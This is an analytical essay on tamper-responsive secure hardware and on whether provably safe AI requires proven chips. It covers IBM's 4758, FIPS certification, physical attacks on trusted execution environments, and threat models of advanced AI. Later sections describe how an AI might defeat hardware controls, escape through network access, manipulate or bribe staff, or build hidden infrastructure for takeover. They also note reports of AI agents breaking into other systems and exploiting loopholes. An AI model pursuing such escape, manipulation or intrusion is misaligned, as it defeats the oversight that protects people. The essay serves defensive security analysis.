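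Smith and Weingart (1998), in *Building a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*, explain how the card, which they helped to design, protects its keys:

1. At the factory, the card generates a secret key inside the sealed package, so nobody outside has a copy. IBM signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. The secret key goes into a small memory that needs power to keep its contents. A battery supplies the power when the server is off.
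3. Several layers of flexible sheet surround the card like gift wrap. Each carries a grid of conductors, and a circuit on the same battery constantly checks them for breaks, short circuits and changes in conductivity.
4. A solid filling covers the sheets. The conductors are non-metallic and so similar to the filling that an attacker can hardly cut through one without damaging the other.
5. Further sensors measure temperature, radiation and supply voltage.
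6. When a sensor detects tampering, a switch connects the memory's power supply to ground. The circuit also isolates the memory's other lines, so that no current can reach it by another route, and the key disappears.
7. The circuit holds the rest of the card in reset, which stops it from running.

The circuit does all this without the processor, because an attack might stop the processor before it had finished overwriting the key.

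The battery-backed memory holds only 8.5 kilobytes. That is enough, because the card can encrypt its other data, store the result elsewhere and keep only the encryption key in the protected memory. Erasing that key makes all the encrypted data unreadable.

Suppose that the valve controller in the chemical plant had this protection, and that the valve's motor accepted only commands signed with the controller's secret key. Someone who opened the controller to replace its program would destroy the key, and the motor would reject commands from the altered controller. But the intruder could still connect a battery directly to the motor. Erasing the key ends authorised operation, but it stops the machine only if some part that the intruder cannot bypass still requires a signature.

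Tegmark and Omohundro therefore suggest adding fuses or other destructive parts that would disable sensors and motors after an intrusion. In some places, they would also have the device destroy dangerous chemicals or biological materials.

### What IBM proved and what it tested

The IBM 4758 was the first device to pass Level 4 of FIPS 140-1, the highest level of the American standard for cryptographic devices. Level 4 then required both physical tests and a mathematical proof about the software. *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* (Smith, Perez and colleagues, 1999) describes how IBM's team dealt with each.

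The proof concerned the software that controls who may load programs onto the card. The team modelled this software in ACL2, a theorem prover, and proved that certain security rules hold through every command, power cut, hardware failure and tampering event in the model. Roughly, one rule is that only the company that controls a layer of software on an untampered card, or a designated superior, can load code into that layer. The team judged this part of the work to be longer and more complex than two doctoral theses. The proof also showed that many of the software's own checks were redundant.

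The analysis in *Trusting Trusted Hardware* (Smith and Austel, 1998) "simply assumes that the physical tamper response works" and does not model the sensors. In the model, tampering empties the protected memory, and afterwards the card may behave in any way, because the attacker may have rebuilt it. Many of the properties therefore hold only if the card has not been tampered with.

Smith and Austel also found that they could not define a tampered card as one without its secrets, because an attacker might have copied the secrets earlier through a software bug and put them back after opening the card, or loaded another card's secrets. They could say for certain only that, immediately after tampering, the secrets are no longer in the memory that held them.

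This matters to a distant customer who receives a message with a valid signature and wants to conclude that a genuine, unopened card sent it. Putting IBM's arguments together, the conclusion follows only if:

- nobody outside the card knew the key when the card generated it
- the card was genuine and unopened at that time
- the signature method is still unbroken
- the card has never revealed the key while running
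- any attempt to open the card erases the key before anyone can read it.

The ACL2 proof supports the condition about the running card, at least for the software it covers. IBM relied on an independent laboratory to test the condition about opening the card, and the laboratory attacked the package in as many ways as it could.

The hardest question was how large a hole the card could fail to detect. The standard required it to detect any penetration, but no laboratory can test this literally because a thinner probe is always conceivable. After much negotiation, IBM, the laboratory and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which helps run the scheme, agreed on a specification based on the drilling technology of the day. Smith and colleagues later recommended that the next version of the standard state a maximum size for an undetected hole.

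The Level 4 certificate combined a theorem about software with a negotiated limit on holes. Smith and Weingart wrote that "no provably tamper-proof system exists" and expected physical security to remain a race between attackers and defenders.

### A certificate instead of a theorem

The current version of the standard, FIPS 140-3, dates from 2019. According to atsec's *FIPS 140-3 overview* (2019) and a guide for chip buyers, AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024), its Level 4 requires the following, among other things:

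- Tamper sensors protect the entire enclosure. At Level 3, they need to protect only removable covers and doors.
- The device erases its unprotected secrets as soon as it detects tampering.
- Built-in circuits protect the device when temperature or voltage leaves the normal range. At Level 3, the maker may submit the device to tests instead.
- The device has defences against attackers who deliberately cause faults.
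- Laboratories test its defences against attacks that leave the package intact, such as measuring its power consumption.
- Developers document what must be true when each component starts and what should be true when it finishes.

A programmer would need such start and finish conditions to begin a proof, but atsec's list of requirements includes no formal model or proof. The highest level therefore seems to require less mathematics than it did when the 4758 passed.

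A Level 4 certificate means that a laboratory tried a number of attacks on a real device and none worked. Testing has an advantage over a proof because it includes physical effects that nobody thought to model, but it covers only the attacks tried. A proof would cover every attack in its model, including those nobody has invented yet, but no attacks outside it.

NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019) states that conformance "is not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure". It describes the main goal of a security system as making any attack cost more than the attacker could gain. Whether a system meets that goal depends on the price of equipment, which changes, and on how much the attacker wants the secret.

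Certificates also expire. NIST's *Certificate #4558* gives the IBM 4770, a successor of the 4758, an overall Level 4 under the older FIPS 140-2, with a sunset date of 21 September 2026. The certificate expires because the rules changed, and its expiry doesn't make the card easier to break into. The rules are still changing. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), a new edition of the international standard on which FIPS 140-3 is based, adds an annex on secure development and manufacturing, but FIPS 140-3 refers to the 2012 edition.

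### Proving that no attack goes undetected

Tegmark and Omohundro imagine a device that provably detects every physically possible attack, using sensors for temperature, electric and magnetic fields, radiation, acceleration and pressure. A precise contract would state when the device must warn other devices and when it must erase its data. They say this approach still needs more detail.

To protect a secret key, the proof would have to show that for every possible attack *a*,

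*time to detect a + time to erase the key < time for a to reach the key,*

with all times measured from the start of the attack or, for the erasure, from the alarm.

Erasing the keys before a known attack reaches them can be easy. Suppose the sensing grid lies 3 millimetres above the memory and a drill advances 10 millimetres a second. After breaking the grid, the drill takes another 0.3 seconds to reach the memory. If the erasure takes a thousandth of a second, it is about 300 times faster than necessary. But if an attack triggers no sensor, the erasure never starts, so making it faster doesn't help.

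A proof that covers "every possible attack" therefore requires a complete list of the ways anything could get information out of the device or change what it does. The Core Theory of physics limits the particles and forces an attacker can use, but that still leaves an enormous number of attacks. Light alone ranges from radio waves to X-rays, and the attacker can choose its strength, angle and timing.

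Experience also suggests that such lists stay incomplete for a long time. Smith and Weingart recall that engineers first concentrated on stopping people from drilling into devices. Researchers then learned to work out keys from the errors a device makes when it is disturbed. By 1999 they could also work out keys from a device's power consumption, and Smith and colleagues asked for the standard to cover this. The 4758 had some protection. The University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* mentions its aluminium shielding and a filter on its power supply.

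A designer could prove something about the barrier instead of listing attacks. If neighbouring conductors in the grid are 0.2 millimetres apart, any rigid drill wider than that must hit one. This follows from geometry, so it holds even for drills that nobody has built. The proof has a maximum hole size, much like the limit that IBM negotiated, so it doesn't cover narrower probes. It also doesn't cover radiation that passes through the grid, and it assumes that the factory made the grid as drawn.

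#### Valid sensors

The grid's circuit detects drilling only through changes in conductivity, so it would miss an attacker who could bridge a conductor before cutting it without changing the measured conductivity. IBM made this harder by using several layers and hiding the conductors in similar material, but a proof would need a bound on the difficulty of the attack, and these measures don't provide one.

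Tegmark and Omohundro hope that signatures and checkable proofs will eventually give people very high confidence in the state of a physical system. But a sensor reading can be validly signed and still be misleading. For example, a thermometer in one corner may correctly report 20 °C while somebody freezes the memory in another.

How a device combines readings from several sensors affects both its security and its rate of false alarms. If any one of three sensors can trigger key erasure, an attacker must defeat all three, but the device has about three times as many false alarms as with one sensor. If two sensors must detect tampering before the key is erased, accidental false alarms become rare, but the attacker has to defeat only two.

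#### Data that survives erasure

Memory can retain data after it loses power, an effect known as data remanence. Smith and Weingart describe three causes. Low temperatures or ionising radiation can cause the kind of memory that holds the 4758's keys to keep its contents even when its power connection is shorted to ground. A cell that stores the same value for a long time can also retain a lasting trace of it.

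To see why cold matters, suppose that the memory loses its contents 10 milliseconds after the power goes at 20 °C, and that this time doubles with every 10 degrees of cooling. At −60 °C, after eight doublings, it is

*10 × 2⁸ = 2,560 milliseconds,*

or more than two and a half seconds. The drill in the earlier example would reach the memory long before the key had gone.

The 4758 erases its keys when the temperature falls below a set level, before it gets too cold for erasure to work. It also erases them when it detects significant radiation. Its software regularly inverts the stored bits so that no cell holds one value for too long.

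A proof that the erasure works would need an upper limit on how long any memory cell can keep its value, whatever its age and history, at every temperature the device tolerates. That limit has to come from measurements, as does the number of row openings that causes a Rowhammer error.

### False alarms and sabotage

A device has to erase its keys before it is clear whether an intrusion will succeed, so it will sometimes erase them when there is no attack. Storing an IBM 4758 card somewhere too cold triggers erasure, as does changing its battery carelessly. Because the card contains its secret key when it leaves the factory, IBM has to keep it within the safe temperature range during delivery.

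After a false alarm, the owner may have a perfectly good card that nobody can trust. An attacker who has opened a card can see everything that remains in it and could build an identical one, so no test can reliably distinguish the genuine card from a copy. Smith and Weingart designed a way to revive such cards. It destroyed any remaining secrets and required a new certificate, which could include a warning that the card had been revived. IBM's support team considered even this too risky and decided not to offer it.

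False alarms would be expensive for AI hardware. If a data centre has 100,000 protected GPUs and each has one false alarm in a hundred years on average, the operator loses about 1,000 GPUs a year, or nearly three a day. The operator could make the sensors less sensitive, but some real attacks would then go undetected.

Saboteurs can also trigger the tamper response on purpose. Tegmark and Omohundro admit that a destructive response could be used to deny service. Someone who can't extract the key from a protected controller may still be able to destroy the key by chilling the controller. If a DNA synthesiser loses its controller, it stops making DNA, which is usually safe. But losing the controller that runs a reactor's coolant valves could cause the accident that the safety specification was meant to prevent. A backup controller helps only if the saboteur can't set off its sensors too.

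Tegmark and Omohundro accept that an adversary with enough energy can probably destroy any single device, but they argue that a destructive response to tampering makes physical attacks less rewarding. That is true for a thief who wants the key, but not for an attacker who wants to shut down the plant.

### A key that left through the front door

The University of Cambridge page on the 4758 reports no known physical attack on the card. In 2001, however, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton, who wrote the page, extracted secret keys from a card without opening it. They sent commands that IBM's software for banks and cash machines, running on the card, accepted as legitimate, then used a cheap programmable circuit to work out the keys from the replies. The sensors had nothing to detect, because nobody had touched the package. IBM later changed the software.

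The attack did not contradict the ACL2 theorem, which was about the software that loads and controls programs. The banking software was a separate program that ran on top, and it revealed its keys through its own commands. The only condition for a trustworthy signature that failed was that the card had never revealed its key while running.

A proof is a good remedy for leaks through commands and replies, because these are digital and a specification can describe them completely. The Knox and Parfait proofs for security modules address this kind of leak. A designer who wants to protect a key needs both such a proof and the sensing enclosure, since neither can replace the other.

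### Memory outside the enclosure

The 4758 keeps its working memory inside the sealed package. Modern server processors can't do this easily, because their memory sits in separate modules on the circuit board. Intel, AMD and Nvidia instead offer trusted execution environments, which isolate a program from the rest of the machine and encrypt its data. According to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*, these environments are meant to keep users' data private and unaltered and to ensure that programs run correctly.

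Tegmark and Omohundro's survey of existing secure hardware includes Intel's SGX and Apple's Secure Enclave. In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on such systems within about a month. Each used an interposer, a small device that sits between the processor and a memory module.

| Attack | Memory | Cost of equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Read and changed protected data on Intel machines; could plant a backdoor in protected AMD machines |
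| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Extracted a key that SGX uses to prove itself genuine |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Extracted keys from Intel and AMD machines; bypassed Nvidia's protection for GPUs |

Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. If a system is secure because attacks cost more than they earn the attacker, a price drop that large can make it insecure without any change to the system.

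TEE.fail exploits the way in which the processors encrypt memory. Let k be the processor's key, a an address and x the data that a program writes there. The encrypted value is

*c = E(k, a, x).*

The function E uses no randomness, so the same data at the same address always gives the same encrypted value c. If a program writes 0 or 1 to an address according to each bit of a secret, an observer who knows which encrypted value stands for 0 can read the secret bit by bit without decrypting anything. According to SC Media, the researchers said this deterministic encryption made the attack possible.

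The most damaging result concerns attestation, in which a machine signs a statement that it is genuine and in a protected state. The Hacker News' *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025) reports that the researchers obtained secret attestation keys from fully updated machines in trusted status. With these keys, they could run AI programs without Nvidia's protections while the system still passed as protected. Under Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, a regulator could therefore receive a validly signed but false statement that a data centre's GPUs run only approved programs.

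SecurityWeek notes that the attacker needs physical access to the machine. Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope, and SC Media reports that neither plans to issue a fix. This is consistent with the products' main purpose, which is to defend against malicious software. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) describes the products' protections as holding even after an attacker has taken over the operating system's kernel, but also complains of exaggerated promises and misconceptions about what the products do.

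Excluding physical attacks may be reasonable for a cloud customer who trusts the data centre's staff. It makes much less sense when a regulator relies on the chips to control the data centre's owner, who can open the machines at leisure. The memory modules in these attacks had no sensing enclosure around them, so no tamper response failed. Adding fresh randomness to the encryption would hide repeated values, and checking the data for changes and replays would stop other attacks, but both reduce speed or use more memory.

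### Enclosures for AI chips

If a sealed GPU had perfect sensors and erased its keys instantly when opened, nobody could get the keys by opening it, and an opened GPU could never again pass as an authorised machine. An inspection made before the GPU was sealed would also stay valid. Tegmark and Omohundro want to limit where and how long an AI may run. Those limits also need keys of this kind, and a chip that erased its keys would lose its permission to run.

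But the chip could still compute wrongly inside an intact enclosure. A Rowhammer attack, a mistake in the RTL design or a hardware Trojan from the factory can occur without triggering any tamper sensor. If a flipped bit makes the GPU accept an invalid proof and somebody later drills into the package, erasing the keys then does nothing about the program that already ran.

In 2025 James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple proposed a design they call flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. A separate processor, whose design outsiders can audit, would monitor how an AI chip is used, and a secure enclosure would protect the hardware against tampering. There seems to be no published test of a tamper-responsive enclosure around a data-centre GPU.

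A tamper-detecting enclosure for an AI chip would be harder to build than the one for IBM's 4758. Heat has to escape through the same walls that the sensors cover, which was already a problem for the 4758. An NVIDIA H100 can draw 700 watts, so coolant or a large piece of metal would have to pass through or touch the sensing layer without giving an attacker a way in. IBM ran a single thin cable out between the folds of the 4758's sensing sheets, whereas a GPU in a large cluster needs many fast connections to other chips.

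Chip makers do not normally supply the enclosure either. AMD offers circuits that monitor its Zynq chips for tampering and erase their keys, but leaves coatings and enclosures to the company that builds the finished equipment. For a GPU, that company might be the server maker or the data centre's own supplier, and a regulator would have to inspect its work as well as the chip.

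## What must hardware withstand if the attacker is an advanced AI?

The designers of the IBM 4758 expected physical security to remain a race between attackers and defenders. Tegmark and Omohundro want to avoid such a race with an advanced AI. In his 2023 talk, Tegmark said that against a superintelligent adversary "trying is not enough", and that the adversary's success has to be impossible.

No device can withstand everything that physics allows, so a proof has to state which attackers it covers. If the attacker is an AI, what the hardware must withstand depends largely on whether the AI is running on the chip, working through people or robots who can touch the chip, or avoiding the chip altogether.

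### Why a safety margin is not enough

Engineers usually allow for the unexpected with a safety margin. If a crane has to lift 10 tonnes, they may build it to hold 50. This works because the load varies within known limits, but an attacker looks for the weakest part. When a laboratory tests a security device, the margin depends on how skilled the testers are. Dalrymple and colleagues object that an adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs.

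Suppose that a chip has a flaw that takes specialists 100,000 hours to find on average. Ten testers working for six months put in about 10,000 hours. If every hour is equally likely to turn up the flaw, they have about a 10 per cent chance of finding it. A thousand copies of an equally skilled AI would put in a million hours in six weeks and would almost certainly find it. (The advantage is smaller for physical experiments, because the copies would have to share microscopes and sample chips.)

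No one knows how much more testing would be enough because, as Tegmark and Omohundro point out, the abilities of today's AI systems give only a lower bound on those of future attackers. They also distrust evidence of safety in general, because an adversary can manufacture or manipulate it, and they consider mathematical proof the only completely trustworthy information. This argument also counts against their own proposal, because a proof about a device relies on measurements, such as how fast its transistors switch, and an AI that controlled the measuring equipment could falsify them.

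### Which attackers does the proof cover?

Tegmark speaks of harm that the laws of physics rule out. In the discussion of Dickson's essay, Omohundro wrote more cautiously of systems that "adversaries in a specified class" provably cannot break. In their joint paper, the two also call for a precise formal model of what an adversary can do.

A security theorem has the form

*for every attacker A in class C, A cannot bring about harm H.*

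A larger class C makes the theorem stronger. But if C contains every physically possible attacker, as Omohundro wanted for the most critical infrastructure, the theorem is false for almost any real device. An attacker could saw through the pipe next to the chemical plant's valve, or replace the whole controller, without violating any law of physics. The class therefore needs limits, for example on the attacker's equipment, energy, time or distance from the device.

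If an attacker's energy is limited, the laws of physics can rule out some attacks. By thermodynamics, trying every possible 256-bit key at room temperature would take at least 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules on a computer that erases at least one bit per key. The sun emits only about 10³⁴ joules a year. A more intelligent attacker would face the same minimum unless it found a shortcut in the cipher or a different kind of computer. However, reading the same key from an unprotected memory chip takes very little energy, so a limit on energy doesn't prevent it.

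Tegmark's claim can therefore hold only for attackers within stated limits, which is Omohundro's version of the claim. Those limits are hard to justify when the attacker is an AI that nobody has built.

### RAND's five classes

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, sorted attackers into five classes for a report on protecting model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training:

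1. amateurs, including many hobbyist hackers
2. professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target
3. cybercrime groups and insiders, such as disgruntled employees
4. leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations, which the top countries can carry out more than 100 times a year
5. the most capable states in the handful of operations to which they give top priority.

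Each class has a matching security level. A system at levels 1 to 4 "can likely thwart" attackers of the matching class, while one at level 5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them. Both standards fall well short of proof. Level 5 calls for formal verification of key hardware components, along with more guards, rigorous inspections of devices and eight independent layers of security. RAND considered level 5 impossible to achieve at the time.

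RAND based its attacker classes on interviews with 32 experts, who helped rate the feasibility of 38 attack methods for each class. The experts agreed much less about strong attackers than about weak ones. Some thought that security level 3 would keep everyone out, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a class 5 operation. A theorem about a chip needs more exact limits than these classes provide, such as the range over which an attacker can change the supply voltage. Someone has to translate "class 4" into such limits, and the experts' disagreement suggests that the translation would be unreliable for strong attackers, where accuracy matters most.

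An AI also fits badly on a single scale like RAND's, in which each class has all the abilities of the classes below it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), describes a class 5 operation as comparable to 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Enough copies of a capable AI could put in more hours of expert work than that and still have less physical access than a single disgruntled technician, who belongs to class 3.

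RAND warns against judging security by what it would cost to develop an attack from scratch, because states develop a method once and use it many times. The warning applies at least as strongly to an AI, since every copy can use a method that one copy has found.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), keeps all five classes and applies them to the theft of research ideas. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, as a kind of insider. Their draft relies on the defences against states, which they think overlap substantially with those needed against such an AI. It leaves specific measures to later versions.

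Both RAND reports are about protecting an AI company's secrets from thieves. Tegmark and Omohundro also want hardware that restrains its owner, who would start with access that the attackers in the RAND reports have to gain.

### An AI that runs on the chip

An AI running on a GPU can choose which instructions to execute and when, and may be able to read a clock, but it cannot touch the chip package. Of the proofs described earlier, a proof that the processor follows its instruction set limits what the AI can compute and store, an isolation proof keeps it out of other programs' memory, and a leakage contract limits what it can learn from timing. These proofs are the best defense against an attacker of unknown ability because they cover every program in their scope, whoever or whatever wrote it.

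Proofs about hardware are only as reliable as their model of what a program can do. Rowhammer and Plundervolt attacks use software alone to cause physical effects that the digital design leaves out. A program can also send information out by varying the chip's power consumption or radio emissions. RAND lists such emissions as a way to steal model weights, and Thiergart and colleagues call for radio shielding and a network with no outside connections.

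They also propose a physical limit on how fast data can leave the area that holds the weights, which should prevent their theft even if other measures fail. RAND says that the weights of frontier models take up terabytes. If the only line out carries at most a million bits a second, sending one terabyte takes about 93 days, however intelligent the AI is. But the AI could send a smaller version of itself, and the limit does little to protect small secrets. A 256-bit key takes less than a thousandth of a second to send, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some valuable research ideas fit into a few lines of code.

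Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to run only signed code, much as Tegmark and Omohundro want GPUs to run only proof-carrying code. But Thiergart and colleagues warn that current chips cannot prevent "composition attacks", which combine operations that are each allowed. For example, one approved program might copy a secret into shared memory, and another might be allowed to send the contents of that memory elsewhere. Proving each program safe separately would not rule this out, so the specification has to cover programs in combination.

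### Circuits that used more than logic

An AI might be able to find physical effects missing from the model. Two experiments with evolved circuits suggest that a search can do so without understanding any physics.

In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used an evolutionary algorithm to configure the circuits of an FPGA. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, he explains that the algorithm tested each candidate on a real chip rather than in a simulation. The task was to tell a 1-kilohertz signal from a 10-kilohertz one, according to Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021). The algorithm built new candidates from the wiring of the better ones, and after thousands of generations one circuit succeeded. It used no clock and no components outside the chip.

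Thompson expected no effect when he disabled the parts that were not connected to the main circuit, but some of them turned out to be essential. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of such anecdotes, the circuit also worked only at the temperatures in the laboratory and relied on manufacturing quirks of that chip. In a netlist, a part with no connection to the output cannot influence it. Someone could therefore have proved from the netlist that those parts were unnecessary, even though the physical chip needed some of them to work.

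In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal on its own. One result was a radio receiver. It had not been given a sensor, but it picked up radio waves from nearby computers and used them to produce the signal that the experiment rewarded. An attacker model that listed the circuit's intended inputs would have left out these radio waves.

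These experiments are good evidence that a search can find solutions the digital model doesn't account for, but weaker evidence about what an AI could do on an ordinary processor. Both searches could rewire their circuits, which a program on a finished GPU cannot do. They also got a score from real hardware after each attempt, and Thompson's solution depended on one particular chip. An AI would need similar feedback from the target or a close copy. A defender can limit this feedback by withholding precise clocks or restricting the number of attempts. With Rowhammer, feedback is easy to get because the attacker can read the memory to see which bits have flipped.

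More recent AI systems also break constraints that their developers took for granted. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour, many involving systems that exploited loopholes in their task or environment. The accounts were chosen because they were surprising, so the collection does not show how common such behaviour is. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems without authorisation, but the companies' accounts describe attacks through software and networks, not on the physical layer. The error that Kaashoek and Zeldovich found with the help of AI agents was in the formal model of RISC-V processors, not in a chip.

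### People, robots and suppliers

An AI may be able to get people to carry out physical actions for it. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that AGIs will manipulate people by persuasion, bribery or blackmail, and consider it risky to give any small group of people the ability to cause a catastrophe. They cite a report that for 15 years the code preventing an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was eight zeros, as an example of how badly people can guard dangerous things. They would replace such safeguards with provable contracts in secure hardware.

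An attacker can also target the people who design, make, install and guard the hardware. RAND's list of attack methods includes bribing employees, extorting them and getting an accomplice hired, as well as tampering with supplies and armed break-ins. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated the methods that use insiders as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker. An AI that controls a capable robot might not need a human accomplice.

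The guarantees that help here are physical inspections that compare the chip with its design, and sensors that erase its keys when someone opens it. They still work if a bribed guard lets an intruder in, because the intruder has to get past the sensors. But they do not help if the chip's designer was bribed, since the chip then matches a design that already contains the flaw. Commercial AI chips offer less protection. Thiergart and colleagues report that the chips' makers exclude physical attacks from the threats they defend against.

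The draft standard also requires two people in the most sensitive areas. Suppose one cleared employee in a hundred would give in to an attacker. The chance that two chosen at random would both give in is only about 1 in 10,000. But a company with 1,000 cleared employees would have about ten who would give in, making 45 possible pairs. An AI that could identify them would only have to get two of them onto the same shift.

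### Avoiding the hardware

An attacker in the third position avoids the protected chip, so no proof about that chip can stop it. The attacker may instead use a device without any checks or build its own.

An advanced AI's most direct means of escape may be the chip's network connection. In the discussion of Dickson's essay, a commenter who favours proof-carrying code argued that proving a program resistant to attack is much easier than proving that it does not threaten anything else. A program might send a series of ordinary requests that happen to trigger an unknown bug in an old database server somewhere on the internet. To rule this out, the proof would need a model of every machine the program can reach. A specification could instead forbid all outside contact, but then the AI could do much less useful work.

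The commenter who warned of an AGI with its own hidden infrastructure imagined self-replicating factories, underground or away from Earth, that would produce whatever the AGI needed to take over. This would require good robots, which the commenter thought were getting closer.

Omohundro proposed that all AIs should eventually run on a single proven infrastructure, but he acknowledged that this leaves the period before then exposed. He also suggested that provable hardware could help find hidden AIs. Countries might agree to a dense network of sensors if each had a proof that the sensors would transmit nothing unless they detected a specified situation, such as a secret data centre in the desert. He said he did not yet understand the dynamics very well.

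A large installation is hard to hide from sensors, because a data centre that draws 100 megawatts gives off 100 megawatts of heat, however intelligent the AI inside it is. A few racks of chips in an ordinary office building would be much harder to detect, and many existing GPUs run any program without requiring a proof. Omohundro's reply therefore makes the guarantee depend on replacing or controlling those chips as well as on proving properties of new ones.

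## Does a useful safety guarantee require proven hardware?

Replacing or controlling the world's AI chips would be very expensive, so it matters whether a safety guarantee needs proven hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro think it does. They quote a lock-picker's remark that security is only as good as its weakest link, and conclude that physical security must be provable to withstand a superintelligent adversary.

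Their argument shows that the hardware has to work, even under attack, but not that only a proof can establish that it does. How much a proof would add depends on what else could go wrong.

### Four premises

Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. A guarantee is no stronger than its weakest assumption.
2. A capable attacker will find and exploit any false assumption.
3. Every proof about software assumes that the hardware works.
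4. Only a proof can establish that an assumption is true.

If all four premises hold, a guarantee against a capable attacker requires proven hardware. The last premise is easy to miss, but without it the others imply only that the hardware has to work.

The claim about the weakest assumption is right when a proof needs all its assumptions at once. Designers can avoid that with redundancy. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that detects objects with several kinds of sensor. If two components fail independently, each with probability at most 1/n, both fail with probability at most 1/n². Suppose the valve in the chemical plant opens only if two controllers both signal it to, and their processors come from different makers. If each processor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a flaw that lets an attacker send that signal, and the flaws are independent, the chance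 that both have one is one in a million. This calculation requires no proof about either processor, but independence is now the weakest assumption. A 1 in 10,000 chance that both makers bought the same flawed circuit design would be 100 times larger than the one-in-a-million risk.

Omohundro defended the premise about attackers in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay by Nora Ammann. He wrote that a complex system without a formal proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, and that powerful AI systems are likely to find every vulnerability. The history of software supports this for large programs, but the claim is less convincing for something as simple as a fuse. The attacker also has to be able to reach the flaw. Omohundro wrote in the same comment that proofs about software are enough if an adversary can attack only through the designed digital channels.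 That would make proven hardware unnecessary in a well-guarded building, but it seems too strong a claim, because Rowhammer and Spectre attacks exploit hardware flaws through digital channels.

Ammann assumes a weaker attacker than Tegmark and Omohundro do. She wants guaranteed-safe AI to cover systems that could greatly help people cause large-scale harm but are "not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles in silico". This limit does not exclude attacks like Rowhammer, which involved no new physics.

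Software proofs depend on working hardware, but not at every step. A proof about a running program assumes that the machine running it works. But if a GPU finds a proof and another machine checks it, only the checking machine has to work.

The premise that only proof can support a safety guarantee is the hardest to defend, because even proven hardware relies on measurements and inspections. Any guarantee about a real machine must therefore rest partly on other evidence, and the remaining dispute is over which parts of the guarantee can rest on it.

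### Adding up the assumptions

Suppose someone has proved that no harm occurs if assumptions A₁ to Aₙ all hold, and that these fail with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. Harm then requires at least one failure, so

*P(harm) ≤ P(at least one assumption fails) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.*

The sum counts a case twice if two assumptions fail together, so it is an upper limit whether or not the failures are independent.

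A proof might rest on just two assumptions, that the specification is right and that the hardware works. The figures below are invented for illustration, and the last column covers the case where a perfect proof removes all hardware risk.

| Specification wrong | Hardware fails | Limit on harm | Limit with perfect hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.010001 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.010001 | 0.000001 |

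Proving the hardware improves the limit about 10,000-fold when the hardware is the doubtful part, but by only about 0.01% when the specification is.

Real proofs would achieve less than the last column shows, because they cover only some of the ways hardware can fail. Suppose that the 1 in 100 consists of a 0.6 per cent chance of a mistake in the RTL design, a 0.3 per cent chance that the chip doesn't match the design, and a 0.1 per cent chance of a fault in use. A proof about the design removes only the 0.6 per cent. The limit falls from about 0.01 to about 0.004, a worthwhile reduction but much smaller than 10,000-fold.

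The limit is also not a forecast. A specification can be wrong about a situation that never arises, in which case the plant stays safe. An attacker removes much of that slack by looking for the situation. Against a very capable attacker, the relevant probability for each assumption is therefore the chance that an exploitable flaw exists at all. Suppose that a system relies on ten assumptions, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of hiding such a flaw. The chance that the attacker finds at least one is

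*1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 per cent.*

If engineers prove one of the ten assumptions beyond doubt, the chance is still 37 per cent. So if Tegmark and Omohundro are right about attackers, proving the hardware achieves little unless the other nine are nearly as secure.

### Does a world model only move the problem?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds thinks the doubtful assumptions lie outside the hardware. He works on software correctness himself and maintains Hypothesis, a tool that tests programs on random inputs and has about a million users. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he distinguishes the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and the underlying reality, and says there is a substantial gap between each of these and the next. He argues that a world model doesn't close the last gap, because somebody still has to show that the model matches the world: "you haven't actually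 solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". He would rather researchers ask directly which threats worry them and why those threats would or wouldn't occur.

The talk doesn't discuss chips, but it implies that proven hardware is a poor use of money if the world model is by far the most doubtful assumption, which is the case in the first row of the table.

His main example is DNA synthesis. He understood Tegmark and Omohundro to want synthesisers to verify that a sequence is safe for humans, which he said would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that they had meant something much simpler. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and a gatekeeper between the AI and the synthesiser would check that each order is on the list. (Hatfield-Dodds's reading was understandable, since the 2023 paper does speak of biochemical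 designs that are "provably safe for humans".)

The list is a good answer, but it makes hardware more important. Engineers can correctly write the specification "The machine makes only sequences on this list" and check it without a model of the human body. The board might still approve a harmful sequence, or harmless pieces that somebody could join into a harmful one. But much of the remaining risk is that the machine makes a sequence without a proper check, which puts the guarantee closer to the second row of the table. In general, the more that supporters simplify the specification to satisfy critics like Hatfield-Dodds, the more the guarantee depends on the device that enforces it.

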